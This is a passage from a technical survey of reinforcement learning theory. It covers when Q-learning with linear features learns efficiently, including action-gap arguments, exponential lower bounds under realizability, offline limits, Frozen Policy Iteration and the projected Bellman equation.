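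One can also derive the smoothness of the error from the problem without knowing Q*. Wang and colleagues do this for systems with known dynamics and an unknown noise distribution. In their inventory example, if demand has a sufficiently regular density, ordering slightly more stock slightly shifts the distribution of tomorrow's stock. The argument can fail if demand has a positive probability of taking one exact value. The exponents p and m, by contrast, describe Q* itself, so a user has to assume them or derive them from a model.

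### Stability and the Mountain Car experiment

The loss can also be quadratic in the Bellman residual. Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, prove this for problems with H steps. They start from a standard inequality for the greedy policy π̂ of an estimate Q̂:

loss ≤ Σ over h of [ average of (TQ̂ − Q̂) over π*'s visits at step h − average of (TQ̂ − Q̂) over π̂'s visits at step h ]

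The usual analysis makes Q̂ pessimistic or optimistic so that one of the two averages can be dropped. The other average is proportional to the residual ε, so the bound is too. Duan and Wainwright keep both averages. When Q̂ is close to Q*, the two policies visit nearly the same state-action pairs, so the averages nearly cancel. Their difference is about ε times the difference in how often the policies visit each pair. That second factor is also of order ε, so the bound is of order ε².

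The argument needs two stability conditions near Q*. A small change in the Q-function must cause at most a proportional change in both its backup and the states the greedy policy reaches. The loss is then at most cH³ε², where ε bounds the root-mean-square residual over the optimal policy's visits at each step, and c depends on the stability coefficients. With c = 1 and H = 10, this is smaller than the linear bound 2Hε when ε is below 0.02, although in the linear bound ε bounds the largest residual instead of an average.

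For linear features, the conditions have a geometric meaning. Each action available in a state has a feature vector, and the greedy action is the one whose vector extends furthest in the direction of θ. Suppose these vectors form a disc of radius 0.5 and the optimal weight vector has length 1. If the learned weight vector points 0.1 radians away from the optimal one, the greedy action loses about 0.0025 in value. At 0.01 radians, the loss is a hundred times smaller. If there are only a few actions, the vectors are separate points, and the greedy action stays the same until θ crosses into another greedy region, where it jumps to a different point.

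Under such curvature conditions, Duan and Wainwright prove that fitted Q-iteration with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) has a loss of order d^(3/2)H³/n, once n exceeds a multiple of d²H³. With d = 16, H = 10 and all constants and logarithms dropped, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes about 6.7 million samples. The slow-rate guarantee they compare against, for a pessimistic method, requires 2.6 billion.

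Their theorem also assumes well-spread data and features that are closed under the backups of greedy policies. For linear features, ignoring ties, this closure condition amounts to linear Bellman completeness. The theorem therefore requires stability near Q* in addition to completeness.

To test the rate, Duan and Wainwright used a noisy version of the Mountain Car problem in which the force on the car can be any number between −1 and 1. The 3,000 features were products of sinusoids in position, sinusoids in velocity and powers of the force up to the cube. The reward penalised the squared force and paid a bonus beyond the goal position, and γ was 0.97. Each data set contained transitions from positions, velocities and forces drawn uniformly at random. They ran 80 independent trials at each of eleven data set sizes, from 36,315 to 442,413 transitions.

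On a log-log plot of loss against data size, the line fitted to the six largest sizes had a slope with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −1.084 to −0.905. A slope of −1 means the loss is proportional to 1/n, while the usual 1/√n rate gives a slope of −0.5.

These six sizes span only a factor of 3.5. The experiment also measured loss relative to a policy trained in the same way on 6.4 million transitions, and Duan and Wainwright point out that this policy may not be optimal. If these features lead to a suboptimal policy even with unlimited data, the true loss levels off at some positive value, and this plot would not show it. The result is good evidence that the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks roughly as 1/n, but it is little evidence about the rest of the loss.

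A user can inspect the shape of the feature sets without knowing Q*, but the theorem's constants and the size of the neighbourhood where it applies also depend on the optimal policy's visits and the weights of Q*. Duan and Wainwright's result for online learning, where the regret over K episodes grows only as log K, also assumes that running a greedy policy from this neighbourhood and refitting produces another estimate inside it. This assumption is restrictive because Q-learning can start near Q* and still leave the neighbourhood, as later examples show.

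### Features that can represent something close to Q*

The gap lemma concerns the Q-function that the algorithm has learned. It is a weaker assumption that some linear Q-function is within ε of Q* everywhere, because the algorithm still has to find a good one. Du, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, determined how small ε has to be when every action leads to a single, predictable next state. The agent always starts in the same state, total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1. Their algorithm finds an optimal policy after on the order of d·log(1/ρ) trajectories if

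ρ ≥ 4ε · ( √(2d log(16/ρ²)) + 1 )

so ε has to be smaller than the action gap by a factor of about √d. With d = 100 and ρ = 0.1, it must be below about 0.0006. For the gap lemma to apply, a learned Q-function only needs an error below 0.05.

The algorithm stores feature vectors together with their exact optimal values. In each state, it checks every action against the matrix

C = (ρ²/16)·I + the sum of φφᵀ over the stored vectors

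where I is the identity matrix. If φᵀC⁻¹φ ≤ 1, the stored data already cover this direction, and the algorithm predicts the action's value by least squares. Otherwise it tries the action, applies the same procedure to the next state to obtain that state's optimal value, and stores the result. After checking all actions, it takes the one with the highest value and continues to the end of the episode, which gives the optimal value of the current state.

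This works because the algorithm uses predictions only to choose between actions and never as regression targets. Working backwards from the last step, suppose all values stored so far are exact. A prediction is a weighted sum of stored values, each of which differs from a linear function by at most ε. The coverage check keeps the sum of the absolute weights below √N, where N is the number of stored vectors. With the penalty term and the misfit at the new pair itself, the prediction error is at most

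ε√N + ρ/4 + ε ≤ ρ/2

By the gap lemma (ties aside), the algorithm picks an optimal action, so the reward it then collects equals the optimal value. Errors do not accumulate over the horizon, and the features need not be closed under backups.

The number of stored vectors stays small because each new one at least doubles the determinant of C, and the bounded feature length limits how large the determinant can become. This gives N ≤ 2d log(16/ρ²), which is about 1,480 in the example above.

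Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound, adapted from an earlier one by Du and other colleagues. For some deterministic problems with ρ = 1 and ε of order √(poly(k)/d), any algorithm needs on the order of 2^k trajectories to find a policy with loss at most 1/2. With a polynomial number of trajectories, an algorithm can therefore tolerate a misfit of at most about 1/√d in the worst case, so the factor √d in the upper bound is necessary, up to logarithms.

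Handling random rewards requires only a small change. The algorithm averages repeated samples, and the number of trajectories grows as 1/ρ². Random transitions would require a bigger change, because an action could lead to many next states and the algorithm would need the optimal value of each to compute one exact target.

Neither ε nor ρ can be determined from the data, and the algorithm needs ρ as an input. Setting ρ below the true gap is safe as long as the smaller value still satisfies the condition. If ρ is set too high, the algorithm may accept predictions that rank actions wrongly. Running the final policy once shows its exact return when rewards are deterministic, but not how much higher an optimal policy's return would be.

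### Closure near the solution

The inherent Bellman error is a worst case over all linear Q-functions, so one badly represented backup far from the solution can make it large. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, replaced it with a quantity that depends on the distance from the solution. The setting is the evaluation of a fixed policy π from recorded data, assuming that Q^π is linear. Let T^π be the backup under π, and let ‖·‖ be the root-mean-square size over the data. The incompleteness function is

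I(r) = sup over linear Q with ‖Q − T^πQ‖ ≤ r · inf over linear Q′ of ‖Q′ − T^πQ‖

I(r) is the largest error left after the best fit to the backup of a Q-function whose own residual is at most r. Without that limit on the residual, it is the usual inherent Bellman error in this norm.

Realizability implies I(0) = 0. The set of linear Q-functions with zero residual contains Q^π, so it is not empty. Each function in the set equals its own backup on the data, so the features represent that backup exactly. For the same reason, I(r) is never larger than r.

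For linear features, Zanette shows that I(r) = βr for some β between 0 and 1. Moving the weights twice as far from those of Q^π in a given direction doubles both the residual and the part of the backup that the features cannot represent, so the ratio of the two depends only on the direction. β is the largest such ratio. If β = 0, the features are complete for this policy. If β = 1, the projected Bellman equation has several solutions, and the data do not determine which of them is Q^π.

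Zanette's estimator minimises the squared error between Q and its one-step targets, after subtracting the smallest squared error that any Q-function in the class achieves on those targets. The subtraction removes the variance that causes the double-sampling problem. For linear features, the difference is the squared projected Bellman error, so the minimiser solves the same equations as LSTDQ. When β is below 1, a small projected error implies a small Bellman residual, because the features always capture part of the residual.

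For a finite class of N candidate Q-functions, with probability 1 − η, the error in the estimated value of π at the start is at most

1/(1−γ) · 1/(1−β) · √( C ln(N/η) / n )

where C measures coverage, as the largest ratio between a squared residual averaged over π's visits and over the data. Zanette extends the result to infinite classes with other measures of their size. Earlier bounds have no factor 1/(1−β), but they add √C/(1−γ) times the inherent Bellman error, which no amount of data removes. In Zanette's bound, incompleteness only slows learning: for the same accuracy, the estimator needs 1/(1−β)² times as much data.

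In the two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, every true value is zero. With a discount factor γ, each backup and fit multiplies the weight by 1.2γ, compared with 1.2 without discounting, and β² = 0.8γ²/(5 − 12γ + 8γ²).

| γ | β | Factor on the data | Repeated backups and fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.3 | converge |
| 5/6 | 1 | infinite | leave every weight unchanged |
| 0.9 | 0.976 | about 1,800 | diverge |

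At γ = 0.5, if the agent starts in the first state and estimates stay between −1 and 1, the earlier type of bound allows an error of 0.32 even with unlimited data. Zanette's bound goes to zero as the amount of data grows, but it requires 3.3 times as much data as under completeness. Zanette notes that the earlier bound can be smaller when β is close to 1 and data are limited.

In the last row of the table, where γ = 0.9, the projected equation has a unique, correct solution, but fitted Q-evaluation never reaches it. Zanette's guarantee covers such iterative methods only if they converge. For a fixed policy and linear features, this is a minor problem, because LSTDQ can solve the equation directly.

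The problem is more serious for control. Zanette writes that the analysis extends to the optimal Q-function by replacing T^π with T, since the main argument only requires the backup to be bounded. But the maximum makes the equations nonlinear, so they can't be solved by inverting a matrix, and the linear argument no longer shows that I(r) = βr. β can still be defined as a largest ratio, but nothing guarantees that it is below 1. In addition, a bound on the residual gives a bound on policy loss only if the data cover both the optimal policy and the learned one.

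Zanette remarks that β can always be computed. For a fixed policy and linear features, this does not require Q^π, because the true weights drop out of the ratio. It does require the average next features at each state-action pair, which take either a model or two independent next states per pair. Using single transitions instead inflates the residual, so with enough data it gives a cautious overestimate of β. Realizability is harder to check. The projected equation usually has a solution whether or not Q^π is linear, so solving it provides no evidence of realizability, which the bound assumes.

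## Impossibility theorems when the optimal Q-function is linear

The guarantees so far assume something beyond realizability, such as features closed under backups, deterministic transitions with an action gap, or an estimate that is already accurate. In a problem with a single step, realizability alone is enough. If Q* is linear in d features, its exact values at d linearly independent feature vectors determine all d of its weights. The rewards in a single-step problem are noisy samples of Q*, so least squares finds a nearly optimal action from a number of samples polynomial in d, however many states and actions there are.

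With more steps, sampling Q*(s,a) requires the agent to act optimally after taking a, which it does not yet know how to do. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups proved that no algorithm can overcome this problem in general.

### Fitting many directions into few dimensions

Most of the proofs use problems in which one good action is hidden among a huge number of others. Linear features normally make it hard to hide an action, because the values of d actions with linearly independent feature vectors determine the value of every other action. The good action can still be hidden if nearly all actions have feature vectors almost perpendicular to the unknown weights, because their values then barely differ.

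In d dimensions, at most d unit vectors can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) implies that there are at least exp(τ²d/8) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −τ and τ.

| Dimensions d | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1/6 | τ = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 148 |
| 5,000 | 518 | 35 million | 72 billion |
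| 10,000 | 268,000 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^21 |

The formula gives a conservative count, since 1,000 dimensions hold 1,000 perpendicular vectors, but the count grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random unit vectors in 10,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 1/√d = 0.01. An inner product of 0.2 is therefore 20 standard deviations from zero, and we can draw an enormous number of vectors before any two are likely to have one that large.

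### Approximately linear Q-functions

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) used such vectors to show that approximate realizability is not enough. In a simple version of the idea, an agent makes 20 left-or-right choices, and exactly one of the 2^20 (about a million) sequences gives a reward of 1, while the rest give 0. Q* is 1 along the rewarded path and 0 elsewhere.

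Suppose each state-action pair at a given step has its own unit feature vector, and any two of these vectors have an inner product of at most 0.1 in absolute value. By the lemma, about 11,100 dimensions are enough. If the weights at each step equal the feature vector of the pair on the winning path, the linear Q-function is exactly 1 at that pair and within 0.1 of zero at all others, so it approximates Q* to within 0.1 everywhere. But the features are the same whichever path wins, so the agent can't use them to find it. It has to try action sequences one at a time, which takes about half a million attempts on average.

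The error of 0.1 is about ten times 1/√d, the scale at which the algorithm for deterministic systems with an action gap also stops working. Du, Kakade and colleagues proved similar exponential bounds for problems in which the transition model or the optimal policy is approximately linear. They also pointed out that the same assumptions allow efficient supervised learning when the data distribution is fixed, so regression is not the obstacle.

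This example fails if Q* must be exactly linear. The rewards at the last step would then equal the overlaps with the hidden vector, so d of those rewards would determine the vector. Du, Kakade and colleagues left the exact case open.

### Exactly linear Q-functions, even with a simulator

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, settled it. They gave the learner a simulator that returns a sampled reward and next state for any state-action pair it asks about, which is more than an agent exploring on its own would have. Suppose an algorithm's policy loses less than 9/128 (about 0.07) on every problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and an exactly linear Q*. On some of those problems it then needs at least

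min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) )

queries, where Ω hides constants. With a discount factor of at least 2/3 instead of a horizon, the bound is e^Ω(d).

#### The hard problem

Every state offers the same k actions. Each action a has a unit vector v_a, and no two vectors overlap by more than 1/5. One action, a*, is the best choice in every state. The rules are as follows:

- Taking a* pays a reward at once and ends the episode.
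- Repeating an earlier action ends the episode with nothing.
- Any other action pays nothing and leads to a new state, except at the last step, where it pays 1 with a tiny probability.

The payment for a* is about 0.53 at the first step, at most 0.27 at the second and at most 0.13 at the third, and this ceiling keeps halving. At the first step,

Q*(a) ≈ 0.2 + (1/3) v_a·v_a*

which is linear in the features 1 and v_a. The formula gives 0.53 for a* and between 0.13 and 0.27 for all other actions, so a wrong first choice loses at least a quarter.

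This must be consistent with the Bellman equation. After a wrong first action a, the best continuation is to take a* next, so the value of a* there must be 0.2 + (1/3) v_a·v_a*. Weisz and colleagues arrange this by scaling the features of each new state according to the actions that led there. They compute the scale for every available action as if that action were a*, so the scale does not reveal a*.

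The learner can then get information about a* only by taking a*, in which case it has already found it, or by collecting rewards at the last step. Linearity forces the last-step rewards to depend on v_a*, but by then all values have shrunk to the scale of 2^−H. With H = 30, a wrong action at the last step gives a reward of 1 with probability at most 3 × 10^−10.

#### Counting the queries

The proof compares the problem with a dummy version that has no rewards and no good action. If the learner makes n queries, with n at most k/4, then in the dummy version there is some action a that it tries with probability at most 1/4. Let a be the good action in the real problem. The learner sees the same things as in the dummy version until it tries a or receives a last-step reward. If n is also small compared with 2^H, the chance of receiving no such reward is at least 3/4. So with probability at least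 9/16, the learner neither tries nor returns a.

With d = 4,001 and H = 30, there are k = e^20, or about 485 million, actions. The explicit constants in the proof imply that the average number of queries is at least 34 million for some choice of a*. Increasing d to 10,001 makes guessing a* almost certain to fail. The last-step rewards then determine the lower bound, which is about 260 million queries and doubles with each step added to H.

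#### Why regression does not help

Fitted Q-iteration does work in this setting, but very slowly. Suppose the estimate for step h+1 is within e of Q*. Its backup is then within e of Q* at step h, which is linear, but the backup itself may not be. Even with ideally spread data, the fit can turn an error of e into one of about (2 + √(2d))·e. For d = 16 and H = 10, an error at the last step can grow by a factor of about 90 million by the first. Under linear Bellman completeness, errors from different steps add instead of multiplying. Weisz and colleagues used this analysis to prove that about H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/δ² queries suffice for a loss of δ, so their upper bound is also exponential in H.

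In the hard problem, only the last-step rewards are random. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent needs at most d suboptimal episodes in fully deterministic problems with a linear Q*, so the small amount of noise in the last-step rewards is enough to make the problem exponentially hard.

One weakness of the construction is its exponentially large action set. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) uses far fewer actions by having the agent build up a vector over several steps instead of choosing it in one. The optimal value is then roughly linear in products of four coordinates of the hidden vector, so a vector with p coordinates needs about p⁴ features. The lower bound is still exponential, but with a smaller exponent.

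*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) recovers these results from a general measure of difficulty, the decision-estimation coefficient. The coefficient is a policy's loss minus λ times the information gained by running the policy, for the best choice of policy and the worst possible problem. When Q* is linear, it stays above 1/48 until λ reaches 2^−9 · min(2^H, exp(d/1024)). Below that value of λ, no way of choosing policies is sure to be either nearly optimal or informative.

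### A constant action gap

The problem used to prove hardness with a simulator has exponentially small action gaps near the end of the episode, so realizability might suffice if the best action were clearly better than the others in every state.

If the optimal Q-function is linear and the best action in each state beats every suboptimal action by at least a fixed gap, a learner with a simulator can find an optimal policy using a number of queries polynomial in the feature dimension d, the horizon H and the inverse of the gap. The learner works backwards from the last step, querying state-action pairs with well-spread features and then following the greedy policy it has already found for the later steps. Once its estimates for those steps are within half the gap, that policy is exactly optimal, so the observed returns are unbiased samples of Q* and errors do not accumulate.

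An agent without a simulator can only follow trajectories from the start of an episode. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that such an agent may need a number of samples exponential in min(d,H) to find a policy within 0.05 of optimal, even if every action gap is at least 1/24.

Their problem has one state for each of m actions, plus a state in which the game is over. The actions have unit vectors with overlaps of at most 1/6. In state i, taking another action j leads to state j with probability

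p = v_i·v_j + 1/3

and otherwise ends the game. Since p lies between 1/6 and 1/2, the game ends at least half the time. Taking j also costs p/3. The hidden action a* always ends the game and pays v_i·v_a* + 1/3. In state j the best continuation is therefore worth v_j·v_a* + 1/3, which gives

Q*(i,j) = −p/3 + p·(v_j·v_a* + 1/3) = p · v_j·v_a*

The negative reward cancels the constant part of the future value, leaving a function linear in the feature vector p·v_j. Neither this reward nor the transition probability depends on the hidden action a*, so the agent learns nothing about a* from a wrong action. The value of a* is at least 1/6, and the value of every other action is at most 1/12, except that taking action i in state i ends the episode with a reward of 1/8. This exception gives the smallest gap, 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24.

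At the last step, the rewards equal Q* and are large enough to reveal a* quickly. But an agent without a simulator reaches step 30 in at most one episode in 500 million, whereas an agent with one can start there. A simulator can therefore reduce the number of samples needed exponentially. With a lookup table, the best known sample sizes are nearly the same with and without a simulator.

The problem remains hard even when the agent can reach every state. Wang, Wang and Kakade modified it so that a* leads to a special state from which the agent can go anywhere. For each state, some policy then reaches it with certainty, but every such policy requires knowing a*.

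Their paper also gives two conditions, either of which makes learning efficient when added to realizability and a gap. The first requires that, for the features φ encountered by any policy and every direction w, the average of (φ·w)⁴ is at most a constant times the square of the average of (φ·w)². Gaussian features satisfy this condition. It excludes features that are zero in nearly every episode and large in a few, which are used to hide the last step in the hard problem. The second condition limits how unevenly a policy's loss can be spread over the states it visits. Under either condition, the number of trajectories needed does not depend on the number of actions.

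### Hard families and typical problems

Each lower bound concerns the hardest problem in a family. It rules out any theorem of the form "if Q* is linear, this algorithm finds a good policy from polynomially many samples", whether the algorithm is Q-learning, fitted Q-iteration or any other.

These theorems do not imply that any particular problem is hard. For each value of a*, the policy that always takes a* is optimal and needs no data, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which member of the family one is facing. The families are also far from typical. Their features are identical across all members, there are usually exponentially many actions, and the informative rewards are either exponentially small or exponentially hard to reach. In many applications, similar actions have similar features, and rewards arrive along the way. The theorems do not establish how often practical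 problems resemble the hard ones. Problems with Gaussian-like features, for example, do not.

### Fixed data sets

A learner that cannot collect its own data may need exponentially many samples to estimate the value of one fixed policy. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* The result holds even if every policy's Q-function is linear and the data cover every feature direction as evenly as possible.

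The cause is repeated extrapolation, as a small example shows. Each step of a 10-step problem has 16 ordinary state-action pairs, whose features are the 16 standard unit vectors, and one extra pair, whose features are all 1/4. Before the last step, the ordinary pairs give no reward and lead to the next step's extra pair. By linearity, the extra pair's value is 16 × 1/4 = 4 times the average value of the ordinary pairs at the same step. If the ordinary pairs' average reward at the last step is r, the extra pair there has value 4r. One step earlier, the ordinary pairs therefore have value 4r and the extra pair has value 16r. At the first step, the extra pair has value 4^10 r, about a million times r.

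Suppose the data contain all ordinary pairs equally often and no extra pairs, and the last-step rewards are 1 or −1. The extra pair at the start has value about 1 if r = 10^−6 and value 0 if r = 0. Distinguishing these cases takes on the order of 10^12 samples, so a learner needs that many to choose reliably between the extra pair and a safe alternative with value 0.5. There are no choices after the first step, so every policy's Q-function is linear.

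A data set that included the extra pairs would solve this problem by revealing their rewards directly. Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a good enough data set always exists. In the paper's setting, someone who knows the whole family of problems, but not which one the learner faces, chooses the data in advance. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities of every chosen pair, as if it had infinitely many samples. With a finite horizon, dH well-chosen pairs suffice, but with discounting the number needed can be exponential in d.

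The difference arises because the same weights appear on both sides of a discounted Bellman equation. A transition from features φ to features φ' gives information about θ only along φ − γφ'. If φ' points the same way as φ and is longer by a factor of 1/γ, the two terms cancel, as they did in the one-feature example where LSTDQ could not determine the value. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, γφ' has length at most γ, so a pair is sure to be informative about a direction only if its φ extends further than γ in that direction.

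#### An easy problem for an exploring agent

Zanette's main example for finding a policy has a hidden unit vector w. At the start, the agent can take a safe action worth 1/2 or choose any vector a with non-negative coordinates and length at most 1. Choosing a leads to a second state with probability min(1, a·w/γ) and otherwise ends the episode. The second state offers the same vectors.

Each w has two versions. In one, every vector gives zero reward, so its Q* is zero. In the other, a gives a reward of a·w − γ whenever that is positive. The best vector is then w, which gives 1 − γ at every step for a discounted total of 1, and Q*(a) = a·w for every vector. Q* is linear in both versions, and the two versions differ only at vectors with a·w > γ. With γ = 0.99, such a vector must point within about 8 degrees of w.

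A data set chosen in advance would have to include a vector close enough to every possible w, so the number of vectors it needs grows exponentially with d. An agent that explores needs only d + 1 trials if it observes exact feedback. It tries the d vectors along the axes, computes w from the transition probabilities, and then tries w to see whether it gives a reward.

In this example, only Q* is linear and the data come from running policies. A second theorem assumes that every policy's Q-function is linear and allows the data to contain any state-action pairs, but the bound is still exponential. For 21 features and γ = 0.99, it exceeds 10 trillion pairs. Even perfect information about a polynomial number of pairs is therefore not enough, although an algorithm that can go back to a simulator for more data learns efficiently under the same assumption.

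### Complete function classes that are not linear

Golowich and Moitra proved a bound for fixed data that holds when the features are closed under backups, even if the data cover only an optimal policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, showed that these conditions are not enough for general function classes. In their counterexample, the learner knows that Q* is one of only four functions, and the backup of each is also one of the four.

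The agent first chooses between u and v. One pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads to a random state in a large group B, and the other to a random state in an equally large group A. Every state in A leads to a final state s_A, and every state in B to s_B. Each final state offers three actions, x, y and z:

| Final state | z | The better of x and y | The worse of x and y |
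|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| s_B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The learner doesn't know whether x or y is better. The data contain the first actions u and v equally often and always end with z, so they cover the optimal policy, which takes the better first action and then z.

Both groups have an optimal value of 1, so Q* does not distinguish their states. But to collect that value at s_A, the learner must know whether to take x or y, which it cannot learn from the data. It should therefore always finish with z and try to reach B, but it does not know whether u or v leads there. Telling them apart by their immediate rewards takes about 1/Δ² samples. The learner can also tell them apart if it sees the same intermediate state twice, once after u or v and once before a transition to s_A or s_B. This takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of states. With fewer samples, the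 learner can only guess, and a random guess loses at least 1/2. For Δ = 0.001 and 10^12 states, both methods take around a million samples, and this number grows without bound as Δ shrinks and the state space grows.

This is consistent with the positive result for linear features, because the four functions are closed under backups but their linear combinations are not. Let f and g be the two candidates for the last step, one for each possibility about x and y. Each has a maximum of 1 at both final states. Their average, which could not be Q*, assigns −0.5, −0.5 and 0 to the three actions at s_A, and −1, −1 and 1 at s_B. Its maximum is therefore 0 at s_A and 1 at s_B, so its backup is 0 throughout group A and 1 throughout group B. Linear completeness requires the class to contain this backup, so a complete linear class containing f and g would need a feature that separates the groups. A learner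 with that feature could identify which first action leads to B, so linear completeness rules out the counterexample.

The counterexample also shows that accurate estimation does not ensure good decisions. The learner can narrow Q* down to a few candidates that are nearly identical at the start and still have no safe policy. Many pessimistic methods pick the candidate with the lowest optimal value and act greedily on it, which can handle this uncertainty badly. Suppose one candidate assigns 1 to action x and 0 to y, and another assigns 0.49 to x and 0.51 to y. These methods select the second candidate and take y, which loses 1 if the first is correct. Taking x loses at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm that chooses policies by their worst-case loss over the candidates, and proved guarantees for it when Q* has a sizeable action gap, or when Q* is linear and the set of feature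 vectors in each state is suitably curved.

### When every policy's Q-function is linear

Realizability requires only the optimal Q-function to be linear in the features. A stronger assumption is that the Q-function of every policy is linear in the same features. Linear MDPs satisfy this assumption. Adding features can break completeness but never this assumption.

With a simulator, this is enough for efficient learning. The algorithm evaluates its current policy by simulating complete episodes, fits a linear Q-function to the returns, switches to the greedy policy and repeats. Since it never uses its own estimates as targets, errors do not grow exponentially. If the Q-functions are linear only up to an error of ε, polynomially many queries are enough for a loss on the order of √d·ε, but reducing the loss to the order of ε can take exponentially many.

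An agent without a simulator cannot restart from states of its choice, and the assumption does not imply that backups are linear. *Frozen Policy Iteration* gives a simple example of a nonlinear backup. Suppose two actions in a state s₁ have the same features and lead to states s₂ and s₃, each of which has one action with a feature of its own. If s₂ and s₃ give the same reward, every policy's Q-function is linear. But a linear Q-function can assign 1 to s₂ and 0 to s₃, and its backup is then not linear, because it differs between two actions with identical features.

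Weisz and colleagues (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, showed that states like s₁ account for the whole difference between this assumption and a linear MDP. In such states, all actions have approximately the same value under any policy. If the agent follows a fixed rule there and treats these states as part of the transition to the next state, the remaining problem is a linear MDP. The agent does not know in advance which states to skip, so their algorithm learns this while it learns the linear MDP. The algorithm was the first to find a policy with loss ε from a polynomial number of interactions under this assumption, and that number grows as 1/ε². However, it has to search a large, complicated set of possible weights, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently. Mhammedi (2025) reduced the computation to a classification problem, but that problem can be NP-hard.

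*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) shows that learning can be computationally hard when linearity is assumed only for a restricted set of policies, such as softmax policies. The proof encodes the clauses of a logical formula in the rewards, so an efficient learning algorithm would also solve a hard satisfiability problem.

#### Frozen Policy Iteration

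*Frozen Policy Iteration* is the first algorithm that is efficient in both samples and computation for an exploring agent under this assumption. It requires deterministic transitions, but the initial state and the rewards can be random. Random initial states alone rule out the simulator approach, because the agent may never see the same state twice.

The main difficulty is that returns go out of date. A return recorded while following one policy says little about the next policy, and without a simulator the agent can't go back and measure it again. The algorithm keeps only data that cannot go out of date:

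1. In each state, it checks whether the data for that step cover the features of every action, using the same kind of test as linear coverage. If some action fails, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent acts greedily.
2. After the episode, the algorithm finds the last step at which the agent took an uncovered action. It stores only that state-action pair, together with the total reward from there on, and discards the rest of the episode.
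3. Once the data cover all actions in a state, the algorithm freezes its estimates there. Later data don't change them, so the greedy action in that state never changes.

After the last uncovered action, the agent visited only frozen states. Because transitions are deterministic, every later policy that takes the same action in the same state follows the same path. The stored return is therefore an unbiased sample of the return under all later policies, and ordinary least squares can combine returns from many episodes.

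Exploration is limited because each stored pair adds a poorly covered direction, which can happen only so many times in d dimensions. With high probability, the number of episodes with a loss above ε is at most on the order of d²H⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, where the largest possible return is 10, that is 100 million episodes. A refined version that works at several accuracy levels at once has regret of order √(d²H⁶T) over T episodes. If the Q-functions are linear only up to an error of κ, the regret bound gains a term of order √d·H²κ per episode, which more data cannot remove.

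A small experiment tested the simpler version on CartPole and an inverted pendulum, using features that divide each state variable into four intervals. The algorithm performed better with freezing than without it over five random seeds. This supports the mechanism but does not test the theorem, because such coarse features are unlikely to make every policy's Q-function linear, and the implementation kept only the 20 most recent covariance matrices for each step.

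The argument fails when transitions are random. A single episode then shows only one of the paths that could follow an action, and other paths may lead to states that are not yet frozen, where the policy can still change. Whether an efficient algorithm exists in that case remains an open question.

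## Convergence theorems for linear Q-learning

The impossibility theorems bound what any algorithm can do with a given number of samples, while convergence theorems describe where the weights of linear Q-learning go as the number of samples grows to infinity. Most convergence theorems do not establish whether the resulting policy performs well.

### The projected Bellman equation

Linear Q-learning can settle only at weights θ for which its average update is zero:

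E[ φ(s,a) · ( r + γ · max over b of φ(s',b)·θ − φ(s,a)·θ ) ] = 0

where the average runs over the transitions in the data. This is the projected Bellman equation. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that if the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, its solutions are exactly the linear Q-functions that a Bellman backup and a least-squares fit leave unchanged. Fitted Q-iteration and linear Q-learning can therefore settle at the same weights, although one may converge where the other diverges.

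The equation depends on the data distribution, so its solutions change with the behaviour policy. It may have one solution, several or none. The one-state problem in which Q-learning diverged, with feature 2 for action A and feature 1 for action B, has none because its average update is positive for every θ. The update is proportional to 1.45 + 0.2θ for θ ≥ 0 and to 1.45 − 1.15θ for θ < 0.

If the rewards are −1 and −0.9 instead, the 1.45 becomes −1.45 and there are two solutions. One is θ ≈ −1.26, where the greedy policy takes B, the optimal action, and nearby weights converge to this solution. The other is θ = 7.25, where the greedy policy takes A and nearby weights move away. A run that starts above 7.25 diverges. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove that with a single non-negative feature and a fixed behaviour policy, there is either one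 solution, which is stable, or two solutions, or none, leaving aside exact ties.

If Q* is linear, it solves the projected equation, because the backup leaves Q* unchanged and the fit reproduces it exactly. A theorem that guarantees convergence to a unique solution therefore also guarantees an optimal policy in this case. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because a run may need exponentially many samples to get near its limit.

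### Divergence when the features are exact

In the two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, the states have features 1 and 2, and both lead to the second state. All rewards are zero, so a weight of zero represents the true values exactly. With equal data from both states, fitted Q-iteration still diverges for γ above 5/6.

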